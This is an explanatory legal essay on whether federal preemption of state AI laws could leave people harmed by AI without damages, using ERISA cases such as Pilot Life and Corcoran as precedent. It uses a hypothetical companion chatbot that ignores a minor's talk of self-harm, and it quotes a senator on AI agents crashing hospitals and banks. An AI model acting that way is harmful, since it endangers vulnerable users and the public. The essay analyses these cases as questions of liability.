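# Federal Preemption Without a Replacement: What ERISA Shows About Liability for AI Harms

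## Tort law, federal preemption and who decides AI injury claims

In the United States, people injured by a company usually sue under state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress sometimes replaces the state claims it preempts with a federal claim, and sometimes provides little or nothing in their place. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal statute on pensions and other workplace benefits, many patients whose health plans wrongly refused to pay for care lost their state claims for damages and gained no comparable federal claim. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have pressed for a single national rule on artificial intelligence that would override state AI laws. Such a rule might likewise leave people harmed by AI without state claims for damages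 or a comparable federal claim.

### The elements of a tort claim

A tort is a wrongful act or failure to act that causes a kind of harm the law recognizes. Tort law sets the rules for remedying such harm.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old boy talks every night to a companion chatbot that plays a fictional character. The developer never asks his age. When he tells the character that he wants to hurt himself, the chatbot continues the story without pointing him to help, and he ends up in hospital. His parents sue the developer for negligence. They would ordinarily have to prove duty, breach, injury and causation, the elements listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

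Duty means that the developer owed the boy some level of care. Motorists owe pedestrians reasonable care, while doctors owe patients the higher standard that prevails in the medical profession. Companion chatbots have no long-settled professional standard, so a court would probably start from reasonable care and then have to decide what that requires of a company whose product converses with users. Breach is the failure to meet the duty, for example by having no age check or no procedure for a user who mentions suicide.

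The boy's bodily injury clearly counts as harm. If he had only lost money by following the chatbot's advice, the claim would be weaker, because courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses.

Causation has two parts. The parents must show that their son would not have been hurt without the developer's carelessness, which is hard if he was already unwell when he opened the app. They must also show that the link between the carelessness and the injury was direct enough, which typically depends on whether the developer could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

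If plaintiffs win, the court can award compensatory damages, which are meant to make the injured person whole and can cover pain and suffering as well as hospital bills. It can also award punitive damages in exceptional cases of egregious conduct. Statutes and the Constitution may limit the amount and type of damages.

The parents could also sue under strict products liability, which does not require them to prove carelessness. They would need to show that the developer was a commercial seller of a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. A developer that took every reasonable precaution could in principle still lose. Courts have defended this partly by arguing that a business can bear a loss, or insure against it, more easily than the person it injures. In practice strict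 liability is closer to negligence than this suggests, because many states call a design defective only if a reasonable safer design was available, and deciding that involves examining the developer's choices.

Software raises a further difficulty because courts long held that it was not a "product", though that has begun to change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a federal district court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a character chatbot and an underage user, allowed products liability claims about alleged design defects such as missing age verification, but dismissed the parts that rested on what the chatbot had expressed.

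### Why these claims rest on state law

There is no general federal tort law. State judges developed most tort law case by case, and state legislatures later added statutes. Federal courts can hear tort suits, for instance when the two sides come from different states, but since the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, federal judges have applied state law in such cases.

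AI has not changed this. In the suits over health-related AI that the Congressional Research Service reviewed in August 2026, the plaintiffs relied primarily on state statutes and state common law, which is made by judges. At the end of September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices are existing bases for holding AI companies accountable in civil courts, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal ban, and injured people cannot sue under it. Ohm praised the common law's ability to adapt to new situations, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which suggests that he does not think adaptation alone will be enough.

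Some federal statutes let individuals sue over particular wrongs, such as errors in credit reports or discrimination at work, and an AI system could cause either. But Congress has not given people harmed by AI a general right to damages. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, but the Act is still only a bill. In November 2026, Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress and were preparing further legislation on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

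So if federal law were to bar the parents' state claims tomorrow, they would have no general federal claim to fall back on.

### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state law wherever the Constitution gives it power to legislate, and its power over interstate commerce covers most of what AI companies do. Some statutes preempt state law expressly, and *The Law of Preemption* (Schweitzer, 2011) cites a count published in 2006 that found 355 of them. Courts can also infer preemption from the structure and purpose of a federal law that does not mention it. The terms below and most of the examples come from *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), which was written for Congress.

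| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | A federal statute says in words that it overrides state law. | A 1994 statute bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of any motor carrier." |
| Field preemption | Federal law takes over a whole subject and leaves no room even for state rules that agree with it. | Arizona could not make it a state crime to violate the federal duty to carry alien registration papers. |
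| Conflict preemption (impossibility) | Nobody can obey both laws at once. | If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, the state ban would fall. |
| Conflict preemption (obstacle) | State law gets in the way of what Congress set out to achieve. | Massachusetts could not restrict state purchases from companies doing business with Burma when Congress had chosen its own, more limited sanctions. |
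| Savings clause | Wording in a federal statute keeps named kinds of state law in force. | Under the federal boat safety statute, obeying federal rules does not free a company from common law liability. |
| Floor | Federal law sets a minimum, and states may be stricter. | The federal statute on electronic fund transfers lets states give consumers greater protection. |
| Ceiling | States may not be stricter than federal law. | California could not add its own slaughterhouse rules to the federal meat inspection requirements. |

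Federal law can preempt a state lawsuit even when the federal statute contains a savings clause that appears to protect it. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the plaintiffs argued that Honda had negligently designed a car without a driver's-side airbag. The federal car safety statute provided that meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, and partly for that reason the Supreme Court held that the statute did not expressly preempt the suit. The suit still failed because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags and other restraints, in order to lower costs, encourage new technology and build public acceptance of airbags gradually. The Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would have obstructed that plan, so the federal standard acted as a ceiling on what such a suit could require.

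Courts have also rejected preemption, most relevantly in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). Although federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear laboratory whose employee had been contaminated with plutonium. Congress had created no federal remedy for people injured in nuclear accidents, and the Court found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would have removed all recourse to the courts without saying so explicitly.

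That reluctance offers limited protection. Adkins and colleagues point out that the Court has applied its general presumption against preemption inconsistently, and clear statutory language overrides the presumption anyway. ERISA contains such language, which overrides state laws that "relate to" the benefit plans it regulates.

There are reasonable arguments for federal preemption. A developer ships the same chatbot to all fifty states. If a jury in one state decides that reasonable care requires an age check, and a jury in another decides that it does not, the developer must in effect build for the stricter jury or sell different products in different states. Supporters of preemption add that expert agencies with a national view can weigh costs against benefits better than a lay jury looking at a single injury. The US Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument in *Geier*. Opponents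 answer that states can try out different rules and that citizens can more easily hold state governments to account. They also argue that no agency can foresee every way a product will hurt someone, so state common law fills the gaps after injuries occur.

This last point is the most relevant to AI, because AI products change quickly and people are still discovering how they cause injury. It weighs against removing state claims without replacing them, but much less against replacing them with a uniform federal right to sue.

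### Injury to one person and harm to many

The chatbot case involves an identifiable injured person, a company that made the product, and a loss that a court can put a figure on. Many of the worries about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, instead concern mass or catastrophic harm. At the hearing where Ohm testified, Senator Josh Hawley spoke of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computer systems with little supervision. Roll Call quotes his examples of the damage: "they crash a hospital ER, they shut down a bank."

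Tort law works less well in those examples. Customers who cannot reach their money for a week have mostly suffered economic losses, which courts are reluctant to compensate under negligence law. A patient who dies during the hospital outage has suffered a physical injury, but the family must trace the death back through the attack, and perhaps through the hospital's own weak backups, to something the developer did wrong. A company can also pay only what it and its insurers have. If the damage far exceeds that, most victims will go without full compensation whatever the liability rules are, and the threat of a judgment larger than the company's worth deters it little more than the threat of bankruptcy does.

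The two kinds of harm overlap. One design defect repeated across a million users can produce thousands of ordinary injury claims, each with an identifiable victim. But lawmakers tend to address the two separately. On the same day in October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers for damages, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A law written only for catastrophes could easily leave the boy's parents without a claim.

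### The argument in four premises

The case against overriding state AI liability law without a federal substitute rests on four premises.

1. ERISA removed state remedies and did not supply equal federal ones.
2. Federal preemption of state AI law could do the same to people harmed by AI.
3. Liability makes AI developers more careful.
4. Nothing else would do liability's work.

If all of these are true, preemption without replacement leaves injured people uncompensated and leads developers to take less care, so that more people get hurt. Only the second effect depends on lawsuits influencing how developers build their models. If lawsuits hardly affected that, the parents in the chatbot case would still have lost their damages, and the objection to preemption on their behalf would be just as strong. The claim about care matters most for catastrophic harm, where no payment afterwards could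 be adequate.

ERISA's effects are documented, but those of AI preemption would depend heavily on wording that Congress has yet to settle. A House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and the reach of "targeting" is open to argument. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would override state AI laws while placing a federal duty of care on AI firms. Injured people would be compensated under that duty only if they could sue a company for breaching it.

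Deterrence is one of the standard purposes of tort law, alongside compensation and punishment, but that is not evidence that liability makes developers behave more carefully.

The claim that nothing else would adequately substitute for liability is the most vulnerable of the four, because a single adequate substitute would disprove it. Regulators and prosecutors are two possible substitutes, since they can bring civil cases and criminal charges, though Ohm warned the senators that hacking and other criminal laws may require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. Companies can also make promises. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding," but an injured person cannot enforce a moral obligation in court.

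## What preemption without replacement means

When the federal government overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with its own. *Null Preemption* (Nash, 2010) studies the exceptions, in which the federal government stops states from regulating something and also chooses not to regulate it. Its main example is greenhouse gases from car exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to let states limit these gases, and argued that it could not limit them itself and that, even if it could, it would not. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's arguments, but two years later the agency had still not acted.

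Nash thought that null preemption had been rare, partly because of political incentives, and that it might become more common. He thought it was seldom justified, but would accept it where the federal government wants to stop one state's rules from imposing costs on people elsewhere, and where a national rule would cost more than it is worth. Suppose one state required chatbots to show a long warning before every answer, and developers found it cheaper to show the warning to everyone. If the warning helped nobody, Congress could reasonably block the requirement without writing one of its own. Nash expected that in most real cases, a state would believe its residents need protection and the federal government would disagree, so null preemption would override the state's sovereign prerogative to protect its citizens.

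He proposed that Congress write statutes that limit agencies' freedom to preempt state law when they decline to regulate. He also proposed that courts be skeptical when an agency claims this power, especially if nothing indicates that Congress intended it. Because both limits apply to agencies, they would do little about a gap that Congress itself explicitly created. They are more relevant to the executive branch's current efforts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), federal AI governance is "executive and voluntary," and an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to litigate over state AI laws. If the task force argues that federal law already preempts those laws, a court that followed Nash would look for evidence that Congress intended them to be preempted.

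The issue in Nash's exhaust example has recently come up again. In 2009 the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which gave it a basis for federal limits. It rescinded that finding in February 2026, mainly on the ground that it lacks the authority to regulate these gases. Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* (2026) raises the question of whether the Clean Air Act still prevents states from acting, and whether it bars state common-law claims for climate damage. The administration had argued in court that the comprehensive federal program preempts state climate laws. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath* reports that New York's attorney general's office called this argument inconsistent with the repeal.

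A federal rule can also remain law but do very little. Congress recently repealed all the penalties for violating fuel efficiency standards for light vehicles. In March 2026 the federal government nevertheless sued to block California's electric vehicle regulations, arguing that those standards preempt them. Legal Planet's *Does Federal Law Still Preempt State Standards Relating to Fuel Efficiency?* (2026) disputes that argument. If carmakers can violate the federal standards without penalty, the standards don't effectively replace California's rules.

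### Replacing the standard and replacing the remedy

Null preemption is too narrow a concept to cover ERISA, because Congress regulates benefit plans extensively and patients lost specifically the claim for damages.

In the chatbot case, the developer's duty of reasonable care is a standard of conduct, and the damages the parents seek are a remedy. A federal law can supply a substitute for the standard, the remedy, both or neither.

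| | Comparable federal remedy | No comparable federal remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal standard of conduct | Federal Employers' Liability Act (1908): injured railroad workers sue under federal negligence rules. | ERISA (1974): health plans have federal duties, but patients cannot recover damages for the harm a wrongful denial causes. |
| No federal standard of conduct | Westfall Act (1988): people injured by careless federal employees sue the United States, under state negligence standards. | Airline Deregulation Act (1978): states may not regulate fares, routes or services, and Congress cut back federal regulation of them too. |

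The Federal Employers' Liability Act is the clearest example of full replacement. It makes interstate railroads liable for damages when their negligence injures a worker, and the Supreme Court held that it displaced state law on the same injuries. In one respect, the federal claim was better for workers than what many state courts offered at the time, because a worker's own carelessness reduced the award instead of defeating the claim.

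Under the Westfall Act, a pedestrian hit by a negligent postal driver cannot sue the driver under state law. The pedestrian must instead bring a federal claim against the United States, and the court decides whether the driver was negligent under the law of the state where the accident happened. This substitute excludes punitive damages, and in *United States v. Smith* (1991) the Supreme Court held that the Act protects federal employees even when an exception prevents the victim from recovering anything from the government. It is still fair to class the Act as preemption with a replacement, because most people with an ordinary injury claim keep a way to recover their losses.

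A missing federal remedy creates a gap only if federal law has also taken away the state one. In the late 1980s, for example, food manufacturers lobbied Congress to override a growing number of state bills on nutrition labels. Congress wrote national rules that states could enforce but not change, so there was little to replace.

The two parts can be hard to separate in practice. A jury that awards damages for a missing warning has in effect decided that the company should have given one. A clause that preempts only state labeling standards may therefore also block lawsuits over missing warnings. *Monsanto v. Durnell* involved this dispute over warnings on weedkiller.

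A federal remedy can be more or less "comparable" to the state remedy it replaces. A reasonable test is whether someone with the same injury could expect broadly similar compensation, through either a lawsuit or a compensation fund. A right to complain to a regulator would fail this test, even if the regulator then fined the company heavily.

Suppose Congress required frontier developers to test their models and publish the results, barred state suits over AI injuries, and gave injured people no right to sue. Supporters could truthfully describe the law as replacing state law with a national standard, but the boy's parents would be no better off than under a law that only barred state suits.

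### Two deregulatory precedents

By the definition above, the Airline Deregulation Act is preemption without replacement. Congress concluded that competition would serve passengers better than regulators could, so it reduced federal control over fares and routes and stopped states from regulating them. Few people would call the result a liability vacuum, which suggests that preemption without replacement is not always objectionable.

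One reason is that the Act left so much state law in place. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, lists state laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots among those the Act did not affect. Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, adds that airlines can still be liable for breaking their contracts, and probably for charging passengers of different races different fares. The type of loss matters too. A passenger who thinks a fare is too high can often buy a ticket from another airline, but competition between airlines does not cover an injured passenger's hospital bills.

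Supporters of an AI moratorium have also pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from taxing internet access and from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. Strictly, the Act falls outside the definition, since a tax neither sets a standard of care nor compensates anyone, and nobody lost an injury claim because of the Act.

The tax ban is also a weak precedent for other reasons. Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, points out that it covered a well-defined kind of law and initially lasted three years. The House's AI proposal would have lasted ten years, and its definition of automated decision systems seemed to her broad enough to cover a city's data-based rules for deciding which buildings to inspect first.

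The tax ban's later history makes the comparison look worse. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, so "temporary" preemption can last. The ban's boundaries are also still unsettled. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Ad Tax on Constitutional and ITFA Grounds* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative agency, relied on the ban in striking down the state's tax on digital advertising. The court decided that digital and non-digital advertising were similar transactions. A California appellate court had recently allowed a tax that applied to streaming but not to DVD rentals, because the two are delivered differently. Judges still disagree about what counts as a discriminatory internet tax after more than 25 years, so they will probably disagree at least as much about what counts as a law regulating AI.

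### How often Congress leaves a gap

The best historical evidence comes from *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, including aviation, nuclear power, cars and genetically modified food, and found that it does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

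Car pollution is a typical case. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers opposed national rules until other states began considering their own. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 but did not override state standards until 1967, when it also let California seek a waiver.

The federal law on labeling genetically modified food comes closer to null preemption. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels, although experts broadly agreed that such food posed no additional risk. Less than a month after Vermont's requirement took effect, Congress barred states from requiring labels, but it also set a far weaker federal standard.

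Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute the pattern to political bargaining. Companies that fear a growing number of state requirements will accept a single federal rule, and legislators who want regulation will give up state rules in exchange for a national one. This could also explain the rarity Nash observed. If so, a bill that offers nothing in exchange for preemption should have trouble passing, and the 2025 moratorium did, losing 99 to 1 in the Senate.

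This history is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, Fu and Phillips-Robins drew on a selection of prominent technologies, and there are exceptions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from many state claims over what their users post, and Congress gave people harmed by those posts no federal claim in return. Second, and more importantly, the replacements that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe are mostly federal rules of conduct, so ERISA would easily count as a replacement. The history therefore suggests that a complete absence of federal AI rules is unlikely in the long run, but it is much weaker evidence on whether injured people could recover damages.

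Bullock agrees that the moratorium had no precedent, but he attributes this to its breadth. Being deregulatory did not alone set it apart, since the Airline Deregulation Act was deregulatory too. He says a ban on all state laws regulating airplanes would have been "totally out of the question" in 1978. The only comparably broad preemption he knows of came with elaborate federal regulation, as in the clause that stops states from adding to federal requirements for medical devices.

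Bullock would accept deregulatory preemption if Congress had specifically decided that nobody should regulate a narrow and well-understood area. The moratorium's supporters mostly made no such claim, and said that federal rules would come later. Bullock worries that preempting state laws first would reduce the pressure on Congress to write those rules. It would also prevent Congress from learning which state laws work.

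He concedes that there is a case for acting early, because premature state rules can become entrenched and a polarized Congress may not be able to pass a series of narrow bills. These are real drawbacks of waiting, but they justify preempting particular kinds of state regulation better than they justify preempting injury claims, since damages compensate someone for harm that has already happened. The moratorium did exempt "generally applicable" laws, though how much of ordinary tort law that exemption would have saved is a separate question.

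### Whether the Constitution requires a federal rule

If Congress banned state AI laws without replacing them, the states would probably challenge the ban under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). That case concerned a 1992 federal statute that prohibited most states from authorizing sports gambling. In 2014 New Jersey partly repealed its own prohibition so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and sports leagues sued. The Supreme Court struck down the federal statute.

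The Court relied on the anti-commandeering doctrine, which derives partly from the Tenth Amendment and forbids Congress to give orders to state governments. It had earlier applied the doctrine to laws that required states to do something, such as have their officers run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy* it held that the doctrine also applies when Congress forbids state legislatures to do something.

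This created a difficulty, because preemption clauses are often worded as prohibitions on states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) explains the Court's solution, that Congress can preempt state law only by regulating private actors. For instance, Congress could make sports gambling a federal crime, which would override state laws allowing it, but it could not order states to keep their own prohibitions.

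It is disputed whether a bare ban on state AI laws regulates private actors. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium*, written while the proposal was before Congress, argues that it does not. The House text placed no duties on AI companies and gave them no explicit rights. Companies would have gained some freedom, but only as a side effect of the order to the states. If a side effect were enough, Congress could turn almost any order to a state into valid preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins go further and treat it as settled that Congress must create an associated federal scheme.

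Riggs argues that a bare ban would be constitutional, though he considers it bad policy. The Airline Deregulation Act is also phrased as a prohibition on states, and the Court said in *Murphy* that the phrasing does not matter. It read the Act as giving airlines a federal right to engage in certain conduct, subject only to some federal constraints. Riggs infers that conferring a right on private parties is enough to make preemption constitutional, and that a moratorium would give AI companies a right to be free of a particular kind of state law. He notes that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the federal scheme behind it was too limited.

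He also imagines that a valid federal statute requires certain drug labels and preempts state labeling laws, and that Congress later repeals the federal requirements but keeps the preemption clause. It would be odd if removing a burden on drug companies turned the clause into an order to the states.

Just Security replies that the Airline Deregulation Act operated within a comprehensive federal scheme for airlines, whereas AI has none. This difference is real, and the Court's mention of federal constraints gives the argument some support. But Riggs's reading seems closer to the test the Court stated, which a law can meet by either conferring rights or imposing restrictions. Contrary to Just Security's fear, this reading also does not make the doctrine meaningless. A ban on state laws that restrict companies can sensibly be described as a right for those companies, but the gambling statute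 stopped states from lifting restrictions, so it created no comparable private right. Still, Riggs's reading would leave the doctrine with little force against federal bans on state regulation of business, and a Court that cares about state autonomy might reject it for that reason.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act tests the two readings because it limits state taxes without creating a federal tax scheme. Soon after *Murphy*, Hemel argued in *Justice Alito, State Tax Hero?* that the decision undermined the Act. UC Davis School of Law's *Wayfair as a Federalism Decision* responds that both sides of the Court seemed to assume in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, another 2018 case, that Congress could regulate how states make sellers collect tax. In August 2026, the Maryland Tax Court considered the anti-commandeering argument but still applied the Act. A commentator on TaxProf Blog thought the argument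 deserved more analysis and expected Maryland to appeal, so a higher court may soon address it.

This dispute matters less to injured people than one might expect. Even on the strict reading, *Murphy* requires Congress to regulate private actors, not to compensate anyone. ERISA imposes many duties on employers and insurers, so *Murphy* would not have saved the patients' claims. A modest federal duty to publish safety policies might be enough to support preempting closely related state laws, and perhaps much more. The Supreme Court also has not decided whether due process entitles people to a reasonable substitute when Congress abolishes a common-law claim. It left that question open in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), when it upheld a cap on liability for nuclear accidents.

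## How ERISA took away state remedies for denied care

In 1963 the carmaker Studebaker closed its plant, and more than ten thousand employees could not collect their pensions because the pension plan was underfunded. FindLaw's *The Evolving Standard for ERISA Preemption of State Law* cites the closure as an example of the mismanagement that led Congress to pass ERISA in 1974. The statute also covered employers' medical and disability plans, so it came to govern disputes over hospital stays.

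ERISA does not require employers to offer benefits, so an employer that found the rules too burdensome could drop its plan. This gave Congress a reason to keep compliance costs low. A company with workers in thirty states would rather follow one set of rules than thirty. A 1973 House committee report said that uniform decisions would let plan administrators predict what was legal without consulting varying state laws. According to the law firm Steptoe, ERISA might never have passed without its preemption provision.

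That provision was originally much narrower, according to the history the Supreme Court recounted in *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987). The original bill preempted only state laws on the specific subjects that ERISA covered, such as what plans must disclose to their members. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills replaced this with much broader wording, and the House sponsor called the result ERISA's "crowning achievement." Patients' injury claims would have had a better chance under the original wording, because ERISA sets no standard for medical judgment.

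### Section 514 and the state laws it overrides

Section 514 of ERISA (U.S. Code, *Title 29*, 2018) overrides "any and all State laws" insofar as they "relate to any employee benefit plan." It defines state law to include court decisions, so it covers judge-made tort law. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a law relates to a plan if it has "a connection with or reference to" one. A negligence rule that wasn't written for benefit plans can therefore relate to a plan when a patient uses it to sue the plan's administrator.

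ERISA's preemption section keeps "generally applicable" state criminal law in force but has no similar exception for tort law. The most important exception is the savings clause, which preserves state laws that regulate insurance, banking or securities. This clause allowed Massachusetts to require a minimum level of mental health coverage in group health insurance policies, even when an employer bought the policy for an ERISA plan.

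The deemer clause limits the savings clause by barring states from deeming a benefit plan to be an insurance company. This matters for self-funded plans, in which the employer pays medical bills from its own money instead of buying insurance. Suppose two employers in Boston offer the same coverage, but one buys a policy and the other funds its own plan and hires an insurer to process the claims. Massachusetts can regulate the first employer's policy but cannot apply its insurance laws to the second employer's plan. The employees may not know which kind of plan they have.

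### Section 502 and what a patient can recover

Section 502(a) lists the civil suits that people can bring under ERISA. Three of its provisions matter to a patient whose plan has wrongly refused to pay for care.

| Provision | What it allows | What it offers the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 502(a)(1)(B) | Plan members can recover benefits due under the plan, enforce their rights under it, or clarify their rights to future benefits. | The plan pays for the treatment it should have covered. |
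| 502(a)(2) | Members or the Secretary of Labor can sue a fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act in the members' interests, for breaching that duty. | The money goes to the plan and not to the patient, as the Supreme Court held in 1985. |
| 502(a)(3) | Members can obtain an injunction or "other appropriate equitable relief." | A court can order the plan to comply. Courts disagree about whether it can also award money for the patient's losses. |

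The court may also order one side to pay the other's legal fees. The list includes neither damages for injuries caused by a denial nor punitive damages.

Even the claim for benefits can be hard to win. A court ordinarily interprets the plan's terms afresh, unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to decide who is eligible. An employer can write that discretion into the plan.

### How *Pilot Life* made the federal remedies exclusive

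Section 502 does not say that its remedies are the only ones. The Supreme Court drew that conclusion in *Pilot Life*.

Everate Dedeaux hurt his back in a work-related accident in Mississippi in 1975. His employer had bought disability insurance from Pilot Life. The insurer stopped his benefits after two years, then restarted and stopped them several times over the next three years. Dedeaux sued under state law, making no claim under ERISA, and sought the unpaid benefits, $250,000 for emotional distress and other incidental damages, and $500,000 in punitive damages.

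Both sides accepted that Dedeaux's claims related to a benefit plan, so he needed the savings clause, which spares state laws that regulate insurance. He argued that it covered Mississippi's rule allowing punitive damages against insurers that refused to pay without any arguable reason. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because the rule came from general principles that applied to any contract. General tort and contract law could therefore relate to a plan closely enough to fall under section 514 but still be too general to count as insurance law.

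The Court's other reason, which had wider effects, was that Congress had listed the remedies in section 502(a) in detail. The Court inferred that Congress had left out other remedies on purpose, to balance fair handling of claims against the need to encourage employers to create plans. Letting members obtain those remedies under state law, it reasoned, would upset that balance. The Court also relied on a congressional report that compared suits for benefits to suits over union contracts, where federal law displaced state claims even if the state remedy had no federal equivalent. The executive branch had urged the Court to read the statute this way.

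In *Pilot Life*, the Court held that section 514 preempted the state claim and that section 502(a) limited plaintiffs to the remedies it lists, even where the savings clause might otherwise have preserved state law. In a companion case decided the same day, the Court let defendants move such suits from state to federal court.

The inference that Congress deliberately excluded other remedies is reasonable for a case like Dedeaux's. Disability benefits are money, and a court can order the plan to pay what it owes, though he might have suffered while waiting. The inference is less convincing for medical care, because a late payment often cannot undo the harm from missing a treatment.

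### *Corcoran v. United HealthCare*

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made the consequences for medical care clear in *Corcoran v. United Healthcare, Inc.* (1992), a case about a pregnancy.

Florence Corcoran, a long-time employee of South Central Bell, became pregnant in early 1989. During her pregnancy the year before, her obstetrician, Jason Collins, had hospitalized her and performed a successful Caesarean section when the fetus went into distress. This time he recommended complete bed rest for the final months. Bell twice refused her temporary disability benefits. Its medical consultant asked another obstetrician for an opinion without telling her or Collins, and the second obstetrician replied that the company "would be at considerable risk" if it rejected her doctor's recommendation.

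As the due date approached, Collins again ordered her into hospital so that he could monitor the fetus around the clock. Bell's self-funded health plan required members to get advance approval for hospital stays from United HealthCare, which Bell paid to review whether care was necessary (known as utilization review). United decided that she did not need to be in hospital and authorized ten hours a day of home nursing instead. She entered the hospital on October 3 anyway, but went home on October 12 because United had not approved the stay. On October 25, while no nurse was on duty, the fetus went into distress and died.

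She and her husband, Wayne, sued United and the plan's administrator, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama, in a Louisiana court for wrongful death. They sought damages for the loss of their child's love and companionship, the worsening of her depression, and its effect on their marriage. The defendants moved the case to federal court and won. An ERISA claim for benefits would have been worth nothing, because the Corcorans conceded that the plan had paid every covered medical bill they had incurred.

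On appeal, only the claim against United remained. United argued that it had only decided what the plan would pay for. The Corcorans replied that it had made a medical decision and made it badly. The Fifth Circuit thought both descriptions were partly right. According to United's own booklet, the company assessed the need for hospitalization, and the court recognized that a patient who learns in advance that her plan will not pay is much less likely to go ahead with treatment. But United made these medical decisions as part of deciding what benefits were available. The court therefore applied *Pilot Life*, which barred state claims over the handling of benefits.

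The court also argued for uniformity. It accepted that liability might deter poor medical decisions, but reasoned that states might apply different standards to utilization review, which would make review more expensive and leave plans with less money for benefits. The added expense is real, and members would bear part of it. The court did not try to measure it or weigh it against the cost of the injuries.

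The Corcorans also asked for damages as "other appropriate equitable relief" under section 502(a)(3). The court assumed for the sake of argument that this phrase could include some compensation. It still rejected the claim because the Corcorans sought money for emotional injuries, which courts did not award for breach of trust and rarely awarded for breach of contract.

The judges then acknowledged that the couple had "no remedy, state or federal, for what may have been a serious mistake." This troubled them because, without liability, bad medical judgments would cost nothing to the plans that relied on companies like United, and plans would have less reason to look for reviewers who were careful as well as cheap. The judges added that this kind of review did not exist when Congress passed ERISA, and suggested that Congress reconsider the statute.

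ERISA took away the Corcorans' chance to prove their case, but they might have lost in state court too. No Louisiana court had yet decided whether a utilization review company could be liable for negligence, and the Fifth Circuit only assumed that it could. The couple would also have had to prove that United's decision caused the death. United could have pointed out that the plan's penalty for ignoring its decision was limited to a 20 percent cut in benefits, which stopped once the member's yearly costs reached $1,250 plus any deductible.

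### Texas's attempt to create a duty of care

The Corcorans had relied on general negligence law. Texas passed a specific statute, the Texas Health Care Liability Act, which required health insurers and other managed care companies to use ordinary care when making treatment decisions and made them liable for harm if they did not. Two patients' claims under the Act reached the Supreme Court together in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004).

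Juan Davila's doctor prescribed Vioxx for his arthritis, but Aetna refused to pay for it. He took Naprosyn instead and said it caused a severe reaction that put him in the hospital. Ruby Calad's doctor recommended an extended hospital stay after her surgery, but a CIGNA discharge nurse decided she did not qualify for more than one day. Calad later returned to the hospital with complications that she blamed on the early discharge.

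The Court ruled unanimously against both patients. It held that ERISA completely displaces a state claim if the person could at some point have brought it as a claim for benefits under section 502(a)(1)(B), and if the defendant's actions violated no legal duty independent of ERISA and the plan. Davila and Calad met the first condition, the Court said, because they could have paid for the care themselves and sued for reimbursement, or asked a court for an urgent order. These options may have been realistic for Davila, who needed a prescription, but Calad would have had to find the money or a lawyer during a one-day hospital stay.

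On the second condition, the patients argued that the Texas duty of ordinary care was independent of their plans. But the Texas law also said that insurers did not have to provide treatment that a plan did not cover. The Court concluded that the duty was not independent, because any liability depended on what the plan covered. The provision on uncovered treatment therefore helped defeat claims over care that was arguably covered.

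The savings clause did not protect the Texas law either. The Court held that even if the law regulated insurance, ERISA preempted it because it gave patients a way to pursue benefits outside ERISA's exclusive remedies. States could therefore do little to let patients recover damages for wrongful denials, whether through a special statute or general law.

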